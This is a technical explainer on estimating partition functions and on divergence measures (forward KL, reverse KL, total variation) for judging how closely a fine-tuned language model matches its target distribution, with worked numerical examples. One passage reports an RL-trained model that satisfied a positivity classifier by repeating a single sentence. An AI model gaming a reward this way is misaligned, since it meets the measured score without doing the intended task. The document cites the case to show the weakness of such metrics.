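# Estimating partition functions and measuring how closely a fine-tuned language model fits its target

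## Targets that can be scored but not normalized

A partition function, or normalizing constant, is the sum of a set of non-negative scores. Dividing each score by this sum turns the scores into probabilities. Some methods for fine-tuning a language model (training a pretrained model further, for example to write politely or prove theorems) start with a formula that gives every possible text a score. These scores determine the target distribution, which the fine-tuned model should match. Training moves the model toward the target, usually without reaching it. Measuring the remaining distance requires the partition function, which has to be estimated from samples because there are too many possible texts to add up all their scores.

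### Sampling and scoring

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words, characters or pieces of words. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the usual way to build one: train it on a large body of text to predict each token from the tokens before it. Most current models are autoregressive, meaning that the probability of a text x with tokens x₁ to xₙ is a product of such predictions:

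a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · a(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · a(end | x₁, …, xₙ)

The last factor is the probability that the text stops after its final token. If a three-token reply has token factors of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and a stopping probability of 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009.

To sample a text from an autoregressive model, one draws the first token, then the second given the first, and so on until the end symbol. To score an existing text, one runs the model over it and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Because the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to 1 at every step, the probabilities of all texts also sum to 1, provided that generation always ends. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020) contrasts these models with energy-based models, which give each text a non-negative weight and guarantee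 nothing else. Energy-based models allow quick scoring, but not quick sampling or normalization. Most fine-tuning targets are energy-based models.

### Three common forms of target

Let a(x) be the pretrained base model and P(x) the unnormalized target. P(x) is usually a(x) times a factor that measures how desirable the text is. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call this factor a potential in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, and say it can come from a model of human preferences, a detector of bad behaviour or a checker of correct answers.

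The simplest factor is a filter b(x), which is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest, giving P(x) = a(x)b(x). The filter might test for a particular word or run a proof checker. The resulting target gives failing texts zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of passing texts the same as under the base model.

Some requirements apply to a model's output as a whole. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) started with a version of the language model GPT-2 that wrote biographies, 7.4% of them about women, and wanted to raise that share to 50%. No filter on individual biographies can express this requirement. Their target is P(x) = a(x) · exp(λ·φ(x)), where a(x) is the base model's probability of the text, φ(x) lists the text's features and λ holds one number per feature. With the single feature "is about a woman", a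 λ of about 2.5 multiplies the weight of each biography of a woman by about 12.5, which gives the two groups equal total weight. With several features, they fit λ numerically by reweighting a large sample from the base model until each feature's average matches its desired value.

For a numerical reward r(x), the usual target is P(x) = a(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where a small β makes the reward count for more. Many people who train toward this target never write it down. They use reinforcement learning to maximize the average reward minus β times KL(π‖a), a penalty for moving the trained model π away from the base (the KL divergence gets its definition below). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the short calculation that connects the two. Substituting the definition of the target into the objective gives

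average reward − β · KL(π‖a) = β · [log Z − KL(π‖p)]

where Z is the partition function and p the normalized target. Since log Z does not depend on π, raising the left side is the same as bringing π closer to p. When the reward is 0 or 1, the target tends to the filter target as β shrinks to zero, a limit that Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use to argue that one might as well aim at the filter target from the start.

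Whatever the form, the normalized target is

p(x) = P(x)/Z, where Z = Σₓ P(x)

and the sum runs over every possible text.

### A model with four outputs

Suppose there are only four possible outputs. The base model almost always gives the first, but a filter rejects it and keeps the other three.

| Output | Base a(x) | Filter b(x) | Score P(x) | Target p(x) | Fine-tuned π(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
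| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

The fine-tuned model has learned to avoid output 1, and it produces outputs 2 and 3 in almost exactly the right ratio. But it now almost never produces output 4, which has half of the target's probability.

Z need not be a probability. Consider an exponential target on the same four outputs, with a reward of 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, and β of about 0.23. The score of each passing output is its base probability multiplied by 81, and the scores sum to Z = 9.0. Dividing by Z gives the target (0.10, 0.27, 0.18, 0.45), which passes the filter 90% of the time.

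### What one can compute, and what one cannot

Computing P(x) and π(x) for a given text takes one pass through each model and a call to the filter or reward. Ratios of target probabilities are just as easy to compute, because Z cancels: p(x)/p(x′) = P(x)/P(x′). For example, we can work out that output 4 is 2.5 times as probable under the target as output 3 without knowing anything about outputs 1 and 2.

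Computing p(x) itself requires Z. In the example, Z takes one line of addition. For real texts, the number of terms in the sum is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) reports an experiment with a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, which means about 10¹⁸⁸ terms for outputs no longer than a couple of sentences. Each new prompt also requires a separate sum.

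No algorithm can compute Z for every scoring formula, even when each individual score is easy to compute. *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions in Energy-Based Sequence Models* (Lin and McCarthy, 2022) shows this by constructing scores for strings of zeros and ones. A string of length n scores 1/3ⁿ⁺¹, and these scores sum to exactly 1. A string gets a bonus k if it is a complete record of a certain computer program running until it halts. Checking such a record is quick, so every score is easy to compute. But Z is 1 + k if the program halts and 1 if it never does, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The construction needs strings of unlimited length. Every practical system caps length, which makes Z a finite sum and so computable in principle, though adding 10¹⁸⁸ terms is infeasible. The theorem is best read as a warning that no estimation method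 can work for every scoring formula, and that success depends on the particular target.

Khalifa and colleagues point out that knowing Z would not be enough to sample from p. Sampling token by token requires the total score of all possible continuations at each step, which is another enormous sum. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* shows that sometimes no shortcut exists. If each text in the target is a logical formula followed by an assignment of true and false that satisfies it, a text can be scored quickly by checking the assignment. But getting the next-token probabilities right just after the formula would require solving a notoriously hard search problem, and under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no autoregressive model of reasonable size can do this for all formulas. A fine-tuned model may therefore fail to match its target however long it is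 trained.

### The partition function of a filter

Z is easy to estimate for filters. It is the sum of a(x) over the texts that pass, which is the probability that a sample from the base model passes, as Kruszewski and colleagues note. One can therefore estimate Z by sampling from the base model and computing the fraction that pass. The passing texts are also exact samples from p, and each takes 1/Z draws on average.

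This can take a lot of computation. Khalifa and colleagues spent about 48 hours generating a million sequences with the smallest GPT-2, and 4,600 of them contained the word "amazing". Some of their other filter words, such as "amusing" and "Vampire", appeared in fewer than one sequence in 10,000. This is why researchers are interested in importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that produces such sequences more often and uses weights to correct for the difference.

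The pass rate also says how far the target lies from the base model. On every passing text p(x)/a(x) equals 1/Z, so the logarithm of that ratio is the same number throughout, and its average under p is

KL(p‖a) = −log Z

In the four-output example this is −log 0.10, or 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For "amazing", the count of 4,600 in a million gives 5.4 nats. Elsewhere in the same paper, Khalifa and colleagues put the word's frequency at about 1 in 1,000, which would give 6.9 nats. An error in Z causes an error in any divergence computed from it.

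### Three measures of distance

The forward KL divergence from the target to the fine-tuned model is

KL(p‖π) = Σₓ p(x) · log(p(x)/π(x))

One takes texts as the target would produce them, asks how many times more probable each is under p than under π, and averages the logarithm. The result is zero only if the distributions are identical, has no upper limit, and is large when π gives very little probability to texts that are common under p. The reverse KL divergence exchanges the roles:

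KL(π‖p) = Σₓ π(x) · log(π(x)/p(x))

Reverse KL is an average over the texts the fine-tuned model produces. It is large when the model produces texts that are rare under the target, but it can stay moderate even when the model leaves out much of the target distribution. For this reason, researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

Dymetman stresses that with a filter target, the reverse divergence KL(π‖p) is infinite if π gives any probability to a text with p(x) = 0. Standard autoregressive models give every text some probability, so their reverse divergence is infinite. In the example, it is finite only because the fine-tuned model gives output 1 a probability of exactly zero, which no real model does.

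The total variation distance (TVD) stays finite in all cases:

TVD(p, π) = ½ · Σₓ |p(x) − π(x)|

The total variation distance between p and π is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no text has positive probability under both.

### Why a high average reward is not enough

The fine-tuned model's pass rate on the filter and its average reward are easier to report because neither involves Z, but they don't show whether the model matches p. A model that repeats one good text passes the filter every time, just as p does. This happened to one of the comparison models that Khalifa and colleagues trained, by reinforcement learning, to write "very positive" text. All 10,000 outputs in a sample were the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, and each copy satisfied the classifier.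 Requirements on averages have a similar weakness, since a model that alternates between one man's biography and one woman's meets the 50% requirement exactly.

Pass rates can rank models in the wrong order of closeness to the target. Dymetman worked with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, 27 in all, so that he could compute every distance exactly. The filter required the first token to equal the last, but the trainable models could base each token only on the one before it, so they could not represent the target. Reward training with a small enough β drove the pass rate to nearly 1 by putting 97% or more of the probability on a single sequence, which raised the forward KL from the filter target to about 6.3 nats. Another model of the same limited class passed only 39% of the time but had a forward KL of about 1.0 nats. Something similar seems to happen at full scale. *The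 Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with a reverse-KL term led to a single style of solution, while a forward-KL term led to several. It also reports that the chance of solving a problem in several attempts fell with reverse KL or with no KL term.

One might hope to rescue the cheap measurements by adding KL(π‖a), the distance from the base model, which one can also estimate without Z. For a model that always passes the filter, the two distances differ by a constant:

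KL(π‖a) = KL(π‖p) − log Z

A perfect pass rate and a known distance from the base show how well the model fits only if we also know the minimum distance for a model that always passes, which depends on Z. If Z is 0.0025, a model that always passes and lies 6 nats from the base fits its target almost perfectly. If Z is 0.10, as in the four-output example, the same model is 3.7 nats from its target.

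## The importance-sampling estimate of the constant

Nobody can add up P(x) over every possible text, but anyone can average a quantity over a sample. Importance sampling turns the sum into such an average. It uses a distribution q(x), the proposal, which one must be able to both sample from and score. The base model and the fine-tuned model both qualify. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(x) changes nothing:

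Z = Σₓ P(x)

= Σₓ q(x) · P(x)/q(x)

= the average of w(x) over draws from q, where w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. It is large for texts that q produces too rarely compared with their score, and small for texts that q produces too often. To estimate Z, one draws N texts x₁ to x_N independently from q and averages their weights:

Ẑ = (1/N) · [w(x₁) + w(x₂) + … + w(x_N)]

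The pass-rate estimate for filters is the special case q(x) = a(x), where the weight is just b(x).

### Unbiasedness and the support condition

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. Each weight has mean Z, by the derivation above. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the mean of Ẑ is (1/N) · N · Z = Z. Ẑ is therefore unbiased for any number of draws, even with a bad proposal. Unbiasedness does not limit how far a single estimate can fall from Z.

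The derivation divides by q(x), so q(x) must be positive for every text with a positive score. Ortiz and Kaelbling (2000), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Estimation in Structured Domains*, state this support condition for Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic models of many linked variables. The same condition applies to texts. If a proposal violates it, Ẑ converges to the sum of P(x) over only the texts that the proposal can produce.

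In the four-output example, the fine-tuned model never produces output 1. This does not bias the estimate for the filter target, because output 1 scores 0 under that target. But output 1 scores 0.9 under the exponential target, so as the number of draws from π grows, their average converges to 8.1 instead of the true Z of 9.0.

Standard autoregressive models satisfy the condition when sampled from their full distribution, because they give every text some probability. Common decoding methods such as top-p violate the condition. Top-p decoding keeps only the most probable next tokens, just enough to reach a total probability such as 0.95, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, so any text that contains a discarded token has probability zero.

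Suppose each output in the example is a single token, sampled from the base model with top-p at 0.95. Outputs 1 and 4 together reach 0.95, so outputs 2 and 3 drop out, and the probability of output 4 becomes 0.053. The weights average 0.053 if one still divides by the original a(x), and exactly 0.05 if one divides by the truncated probabilities. The second calculation is valid importance sampling, but it estimates the wrong sum because it leaves out the scores of outputs 2 and 3. Using the truncated probabilities gives the right Z only if the target has no score outside the truncated set, for instance because it is defined from the truncated base model. Changing the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities, is safer because every text remains possible. One only has to compute q(x) at the same temperature.

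### The size of the error

The variance of a single weight is its mean square minus the square of its mean:

Var(w) = Σₓ q(x) · w(x)² − Z²

Substituting P(x) = Z · p(x) and dividing by Z² gives

Var(w)/Z² = Σₓ p(x)²/q(x) − 1 = χ²(p‖q)

The right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows quickly when q is much smaller than p on texts that have non-negligible probability under the target. Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N, so the relative variance of Ẑ is χ²(p‖q)/N. The square root of this is the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of Z.

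Ortiz and Kaelbling point out that the ideal proposal is the target itself. Every weight would then be P(x)/p(x) = Z, so one draw would give Z exactly. This proposal is unusable because computing its probabilities requires Z. Ortiz and Kaelbling also note that the variance goes to infinity as the proposal's probability for any one relevant outcome goes to zero, and advise using proposals that spread their probability widely. Owen (2018) warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

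The four-output example with the filter target shows how much depends on the proposal:

| | Draws from base a | Draws from fine-tuned π |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of output 1 | 0 | (never occurs) |
| Weight of output 2 | 1 | 0.0501 |
| Weight of output 3 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| Weight of output 4 | 1 | 50 |
| χ²(p‖q) | 9 | 249 |
| Relative standard error, N = 1,000 | 9.5% | 50% |

For the base model, the sum is 3 + 2 + 5 − 1 = 9. About 100 of 1,000 draws pass the filter, and the estimate usually falls between 0.09 and 0.11. For the fine-tuned model, the sum is 0.15 + 0.10 + 250 − 1, and nearly all of it comes from output 4. A sample of 1,000 contains output 4 once on average, and that draw adds 0.05 to the estimate, which is half of Z. About 37% of samples do not contain output 4 and give an estimate of 0.05.

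The base model is thus the better proposal, even though 90% of its draws are a text with a score of zero. The fine-tuned model never draws that text, but it would need about 28 times as many draws to reach the same precision. A proposal that often produces useless texts is much less of a problem than one that rarely produces an important text.

### Why the weights of long texts vary so much

The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, and so is the ratio of two such probabilities. With a filter target and draws from the fine-tuned model,

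w(x) = b(x) · [a(x₁)/π(x₁)] · [a(x₂ | x₁)/π(x₂ | x₁)] · …

Small differences between the models at each token therefore compound. Suppose every text passes the filter and the ratio at each token is 1.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The mean weight is 1 at any length, but the relative variance after n tokens is 1.09ⁿ − 1, which is about 30 at 40 tokens and 5,500 at 100. With 1,000 draws, the relative standard error is 17% at 40 tokens and 235% at 100. At 100 tokens, roughly seven in ten weights lie between 0.0004 and 0.2, and rare texts with far larger weights bring the mean up to 1.

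*Monte Carlo methods*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, describes the same growth for Gaussian distributions. The error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of draws in any number of dimensions, but the constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For texts, length corresponds to the number of dimensions.

Draws from the base model avoid the compounding, because a(x) cancels and leaves w(x) = b(x) for a filter or exp(r(x)/β) for a reward. But a reward alone can spread the weights widely. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write positive text, using β = 0.1 and the reward log φ(x), where φ(x) is a classifier's probability that the text is positive. A base-model draw then has weight φ(x)¹⁰, which is about 0.35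 when φ(x) is 0.9 and about 0.001 when φ(x) is 0.5.

Such numbers also cause trouble for computers. A 500-token text with a typical token probability of 0.05 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵⁰, which standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If P(x) and q(x) both become zero, the weight is 0/0. The remedy is to add up the logarithms of the token probabilities and compute the log-weight ℓ(x) = log P(x) − log q(x). To average the weights without creating numbers too large or small to store, one subtracts the largest log-weight m first and adds it back at the end:

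log Ẑ = m + log[(1/N) · Σᵢ exp(ℓ(xᵢ) − m)]

For log-weights of 1,000, 998 and 995, subtracting the largest before exponentiating gives an estimated log constant of 1,000 + log[(1 + 0.135 + 0.007)/3] = 999.03, although exp(1,000) would overflow. Texts that fail a filter have a log-weight of minus infinity, so they add zero to the sum but still count towards the number of samples, N.

Averaging the log-weights directly would tend to underestimate log Z, because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. For the same reason, log Ẑ is somewhat below log Z on average, even though Ẑ is unbiased.

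### Averages under the target

The same draws can also estimate averages under p, such as the share of the target's texts that are about women. For any function f(x),

average of f under p = Σₓ p(x)f(x) = (average of w·f under q) / (average of w under q)

because the denominator is Z. Self-normalized importance sampling replaces both averages by their sample versions:

Σᵢ w(xᵢ)f(xᵢ) / Σᵢ w(xᵢ)

Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so the formula can be used without knowing Z. Khalifa and colleagues used it to fit λ, with weights exp(λ·φ(x)), and stopped when the squared distance between the weighted feature averages and the desired values fell below 0.01. The formula cannot estimate Z itself, because setting f(x) = 1 always gives 1.

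Dividing one estimate by another introduces a bias. UBC's *Importance Sampling*, another set of lecture slides, notes that the result is biased for a finite sample but converges to the right value as the sample grows. The bias is roughly

−(1/N) · Σₓ [p(x)²/q(x)] · [f(x) − μ]

where μ is the true average of f. Its size shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the standard error, which shrinks with 1/√N. With enough draws the bias becomes negligible.

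The bias can be serious with too few draws. Suppose we use 1,000 draws from the fine-tuned model to estimate the target probability of output 4, which is 0.5. If output 4 appears k times, the estimate is about k/(k + 1), which is 0 if output 4 never appears, 0.5 if it appears once and 0.67 if it appears twice. The average estimate over all possible samples is 0.37, and the approximate formula gives 0.375. With 100,000 draws, the bias is about 0.001, compared with a standard error of 0.025. Estimates from base-model draws don't have this bias here, because all passing texts have the same weight.

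### Estimating the constant during training

Some training methods produce an estimate of Z as a by-product. Distributional policy gradient training, which Khalifa and colleagues used, repeatedly draws texts, computes their importance weights, and updates the model to raise each text's log-probability in proportion to its weight. This lowers the forward KL divergence from the target. Since training already requires the weights, averaging them to estimate Z adds almost no computation.

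Khalifa and colleagues estimated Z by averaging the importance weights within each training step, then averaging the results over all steps so far. They drew samples from a proposal that began as the base model, and replaced it with the trained model whenever the trained model was closer to the target. They needed the running estimate of Z to judge which was closer.

Go and colleagues simplified this by always drawing from the current model π. After the N-th draw, the estimate is

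Z_N = [(N − 1) · Z_{N−1} + P(x_N)/π(x_N)] / N

They call this a moving average, but it never drops old draws. It is the plain average of all weights since training began.

The effect of an error in Z on training depends on which divergence is minimized. For forward KL, the error only changes the size of the steps. For reverse KL, log Z is a constant that averages out of the update. For total variation distance, the error matters more, because training raises the probability of a text if π(x) is below P(x)/Z and lowers it otherwise. If the estimate of Z is half the true value, training will raise the probability of texts that the model already produces up to twice as often as the target distribution would.

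The average of P(x)/π(x) under the model π is Z for any parameters of the model, so draws from every stage of training can go into one estimate. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, subtract Z from the weights to reduce the noise in the updates, and note that Z does not depend on the model. The corresponding quantity in ordinary reinforcement learning is the model's average reward, which changes with every update and needs a new estimate each time.

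The draws are dependent, because earlier texts influenced the model that produced the later ones. But each weight has mean Z given the draws before it, so it also has mean Z overall, and the errors of different draws are uncorrelated. The variance of the running average is therefore the sum of the individual variances divided by N². If the model gets closer to the target in chi-squared divergence, new weights have lower variance and the estimate improves faster.

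Ortiz and Kaelbling, who proposed training a proposal while estimating a sum with it, caution that giving the more precise steps more influence on the average can destroy unbiasedness. The average stays unbiased if the steps have equal influence or any other weighting fixed in advance. Weighting each step by the inverse of its sample variance can bias the average, because the variance comes from the same draws as the estimate. In the four-output example, a batch from π without output 4 has almost identical importance weights and gives 0.05, while a batch with output 4 has a much larger sample variance. Inverse-variance weighting would therefore almost ignore the batches with output 4 and settle near 0.05, half the true value.

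Equal influence also means that a very large weight early in training takes a long time to fade. Go and colleagues report that the word "Wikileaks" appears in about 8 of every million base-model texts, so a filter for it has a Z of 0.000008. They trained for 5,000 epochs with batches of 258 texts, or about 1.3 million draws. Suppose the word appears once in the first batch, as it would in about one run in 500. The model is still close to the base, so the weight is about 1 and the estimate jumps to 1/258, nearly 500 times Z. At the end of training, this one draw would still add about 10% of Z to the estimate, however accurate the later weights were.

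An exponential moving average, which gives old values less and less weight, would remove the effect of such an outlier sooner. Go and colleagues used one, with a decay factor of 0.99, for the average reward in their updates. That average changes during training, but Z does not, so discounting old draws would stop the estimate of Z from becoming more precise.

### A test against a known constant

Go and colleagues tested the running estimate on a target whose Z they could calculate. The reward was 1 for texts containing "amazing" and 0 for all others. If a fraction s of base-model texts contain the word, then

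Z = 1 + s · (exp(1/β) − 1)

They put s at about 1 in 1,000 and obtained the reference value of Z by simulating draws at the word's known frequency. They then trained the small GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on texts of up to 40 tokens, using forward KL, reverse KL, total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the two KL divergences. The running estimate converged to the reference value in all four cases. Models trained with the estimate did not differ significantly from models trained with the reference value. They show these results as training curves and do not report numerical errors for the final estimates.

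The reference value is accurate only if the frequency used to compute it is accurate. Korbak and colleagues give a lower frequency, 1 in 10,000, for the same word and the same size of GPT-2. At β = 0.1, Z would be 3.2 with their frequency and 23 with the one Go and colleagues used. The curves converged to the reference value, which suggests that Go and colleagues had the right frequency for their own setup.

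The target was also an easy one. Even if training had left the model identical to the base, the relative variance of a single weight would have been at most 1/s − 1 = 999 for any β, giving a relative standard error below 3% over 1.3 million draws. The same calculation for "Wikileaks" gives an error of up to 31%, so for rare words the running estimate is reliable only if training makes the model a much better proposal than the base.

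## From the constant to KL divergence and total variation distance

All three distances to the target contain p(x). Replacing p(x) with P(x)/Z expresses each distance in terms of Z and an average that can be estimated from samples. The distances differ in which texts the samples must cover and in how an error in Z affects them.

### Forward KL

Putting P(x)/Z into the definition of the forward divergence gives

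KL(p‖π) = −log Z + Σₓ p(x) · log(P(x)/π(x))

The remaining sum is an average under the target, which one cannot sample. Khalifa and colleagues therefore rewrite it as a weighted average over a proposal q:

KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) · average over q of w(x) · log(P(x)/π(x))

One draws texts from the proposal q, scores each under the target formula, q and the fine-tuned model π, and averages the results. One can reuse the same texts for any number of fine-tuned models, because only the last logarithm contains π.

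In the four-output example, −log Z is 2.303. The log-ratios log(P/π) are −2.994, −2.996 and 3.912 for outputs 2, 3 and 4, and their average under the target is 0.459. Adding this average to −log Z gives a forward KL of 2.76 nats. Only output 4 raises the KL, so the sample must include it often enough. A sample of 1,000 texts from the base model contains output 4 about 50 times, which gives a standard error of about 0.36 nats. If a sample from the fine-tuned model misses output 4, the estimate falls close to zero.

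Self-normalization handles the factor 1/Z by dividing by the total weight of the current draws, whereas Khalifa and colleagues divide by their running estimate of Z. The weights in the current batch may not average to that estimate, and this mismatch greatly affects the result for rare filters. For example, the "Wikileaks" filter has a Z of 0.000008. If the true forward KL is 1 nat, its two terms are 11.74 and −10.74. If the running estimate is 10% too low, the terms become 11.84 and −11.93, and the estimated KL is −0.09. With self-normalized weights, the same error would change only −log Z, giving an estimate of 1.11.

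When the N draws come from the fine-tuned model and are also used to compute Ẑ, the self-normalized estimate equals log N minus the entropy of the normalized weights, so it always lies between 0 and log N. With 1,000 draws it cannot exceed 6.9 nats, however far the model is from the target.

### Reverse KL

The same substitution in the reverse divergence gives

KL(π‖p) = log Z + average over π of log(π(x)/P(x))

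This average can be estimated using only unweighted samples from the fine-tuned model. In the example it is 2.988, and adding log 0.10 gives a reverse KL of 0.685 nats. The average is easy to estimate because 999 draws in 1,000 have a log-ratio between 2.99 and 3.00. With 1,000 draws, its standard error is about 0.007. Estimating log Z from 1,000 base-model draws adds an error of about 0.095, so nearly all the uncertainty in the KL estimate comes from log Z.

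For a target of the form P(x) = a(x)b(x), the logarithm splits into parts:

KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖a) − average over π of log b(x) + log Z

The divergence from the base model is between two ordinary language models. For a reward target, log b(x) is r(x)/β, so the middle term is the negative of the average reward divided by β. For a hard filter, the middle term is zero if every text the model can produce passes, and infinite otherwise.

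Failures are common in practice. Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 by ordinary supervised learning on about 4,100 of its own texts containing "amazing". The version with the lowest loss on held-out texts used the word in only 56% of its outputs, and later versions used it more often only as they overfitted the training texts. At a 44% failure rate, a few texts are enough to show that the reverse KL is infinite. But if a model fails only once in 1,000 texts, 37% of samples of size 1,000 contain no failure and give a finite estimate, even though the true value is infinite.

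Giving failing texts a small positive b(x) removes the infinity but makes the result depend on the number chosen. At a 44% failure rate, the middle term is 3.0 nats if b(x) is 0.001 for failures and 6.1 nats if it is 0.000001. It is more informative to report the pass rate s separately and to measure the divergence of the passing outputs alone:

KL(π given a pass ‖ p) = average over passing outputs of log(π(x)/a(x)) − log s + log Z

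Forward KL needs no such repair, because failing texts have a weight of zero.

### Total variation distance

One can write the total variation distance as an average over any proposal that covers both the target and the model:

TVD(p, π) = ½ · average over q of |π(x)/q(x) − P(x)/(Z·q(x))|

This absolute-difference form takes almost no extra computation during some kinds of training. Korbak and colleagues scale each update by P(x)/q(x) − Z·π(x)/q(x), which is the same difference multiplied by −Z. Averaging the absolute value of this factor and dividing by 2Z gives the total variation distance.

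The two distributions each sum to 1, so the total amount by which π exceeds p on some texts equals the total by which it falls short on others. Counting only the excess gives a one-sided form:

TVD(p, π) = average over π of max(0, 1 − P(x)/(Z·π(x)))

A text contributes 0 if the model produces it too rarely or at the right rate, and up to 1 if the model produces it too often. A text that fails a hard filter contributes 1. Because every value lies between 0 and 1, the standard error cannot exceed 0.5/√N, or 0.016 with 1,000 samples. Once Z is known, samples from the model are therefore enough to estimate the total variation distance.

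In the example the true distance is ½ · (0.299 + 0.200 + 0.499) = 0.499. The one-sided form gets 0.299 from output 2, 0.200 from output 3 and nothing from output 4, so missing output 4 hardly matters. The absolute-difference form, with draws from the fine-tuned model π, gets half its total from output 4. Before halving, each draw of output 4 contributes 499 and any other draw contributes about 0.5. The estimate from 1,000 draws is therefore 0.25 if output 4 never appears, 0.50 if it appears once and 1.25 if it appears four times, although a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Both forms have the same average, but only the one-sided form is reliable with draws from π.

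### How an error in the constant spreads

The table shows the estimates for the four-output example when the estimated constant Ẑ is wrong by a factor of two and every other average is exact. The forward KL estimate divides by Ẑ directly, without self-normalization.

| | Ẑ = 0.05 | Ẑ = 0.10 (true) | Ẑ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 3.91 | 2.76 | 1.84 |
| Reverse KL | −0.008 | 0.685 | 1.378 |
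| TVD, absolute-difference form | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| TVD, one-sided form | 0 | 0.499 | 0.749 |

Using the estimate Ẑ in place of Z shifts the reverse KL by exactly log(Ẑ/Z). An estimate 10% too high adds 0.095 nats, and an estimate half the true value subtracts 0.693 nats, whatever the model or target. A confidence interval for log Z therefore adds the same width to the reverse KL, which makes the error easy to report.

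With self-normalized weights, a wrong Ẑ shifts forward KL by the same amount in the opposite direction. Dividing directly by Ẑ makes the shift also depend on the average log-ratio, as in the "Wikileaks" calculation.

The one-sided TVD rises and falls with Ẑ, but an error in Ẑ changes it by at most |Z/Ẑ − 1|. An estimate of Z that is 10% too high can raise it by at most 0.09. For the absolute-difference form, the limit is half as large, and changes for different outputs can also cancel. In the example, halving Ẑ doubles every target probability, which closes the gap for outputs 2 and 3 and widens it for output 4. These changes cancel because output 4 has half of the target's probability and outputs 2 and 3 have the rest.

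The error in the Ẑ = 0.05 column is realistic, because samples from the fine-tuned model give that value whenever they miss output 4. Reverse KL and the one-sided TVD computed with this value are both near zero, even though the model leaves out half of the target.

### Comparing models without the constant

Many evaluations only ask which of two models is closer to the target. For reverse KL, log Z appears in both estimates and cancels:

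KL(π‖p) − KL(π′‖p) = average over π of log(π(x)/P(x)) − average over π′ of log(π′(x)/P(x))

Suppose a second model gives outputs 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Its average log-ratio is 2.498, against 2.988 for the original model, so it is 0.490 nats closer to the target in reverse KL divergence. With 1,000 draws from each model, this difference has a standard error of about 0.02. With Ẑ = 0.05, the estimated divergences would be −0.008 for the original model and −0.498 for the second. Both are impossible because KL divergence can't be negative, but the ranking and the difference are still correct.

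People who train with a KL penalty already make this comparison when they compare penalized rewards, because the penalized reward equals −β · KL(π‖p) plus the constant β · log Z. If β is 0.1 and two models reach penalized rewards of 0.50 and 0.47, the first is (0.50 − 0.47)/0.1 = 0.3 nats closer to the target p. The comparison requires the same reward function, β and prompts, because changing any of them changes Z. Two runs with different values of β also have different targets, so their penalized rewards alone don't show which model fits its target better.

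For forward KL, log Z cancels but the factor 1/Z remains:

KL(p‖π) − KL(p‖π′) = (1/Z) · average over q of w(x) · log(π′(x)/π(x))

A wrong constant scales the gap between the two models but cannot reverse their ranking, provided that both are evaluated on the same draws. In the example, the gap is 2.54 nats, and an estimate of 0.05 for Z would double it. Khalifa and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they decide whether to replace the proposal, so they would have made the same decisions with any positive number in place of their running estimate of Z.

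This cancellation does not occur for total variation distance. At Ẑ = 0.05, the one-sided form gives 0 for both models in the example, although the true distances are 0.499 and 0.300. Khalifa and colleagues nevertheless found that total variation distance worked about as well as forward KL for choosing proposals. They trained toward filters for the words "Vampire", "Paris" and "US", which differ greatly in rarity, using three random seeds for each. Training converged at similar speeds with either distance, and much more slowly when the proposal stayed fixed at the base model.

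### Why estimates can be negative

A KL divergence is never negative, but the log-ratio of a single text can be. In the example, log(π/a) for output 4 is −3.91, because the fine-tuned model produces that output one-fiftieth as often as the base model. If a small sample contains several such texts, the average log-ratio can fall below zero. A low estimate of Z can also make the average negative in a large sample, as in the table.

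If both parts of the reverse-KL estimate use the same draws from π, the estimate cannot be negative. It is then the logarithm of the average weight minus the average log-weight, and the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. The estimate can still be inaccurate. If the sample misses output 4, the remaining weights are almost equal and the estimate is almost zero.

To estimate the divergence from the base model, many reinforcement-learning libraries use a correction that Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds a(x)/π(x) − 1 to each log-ratio. The correction does not change the expected value if π can produce every text that a can, because the average of a(x)/π(x) under π is then 1. Each corrected term is non-negative because log t ≤ t − 1.

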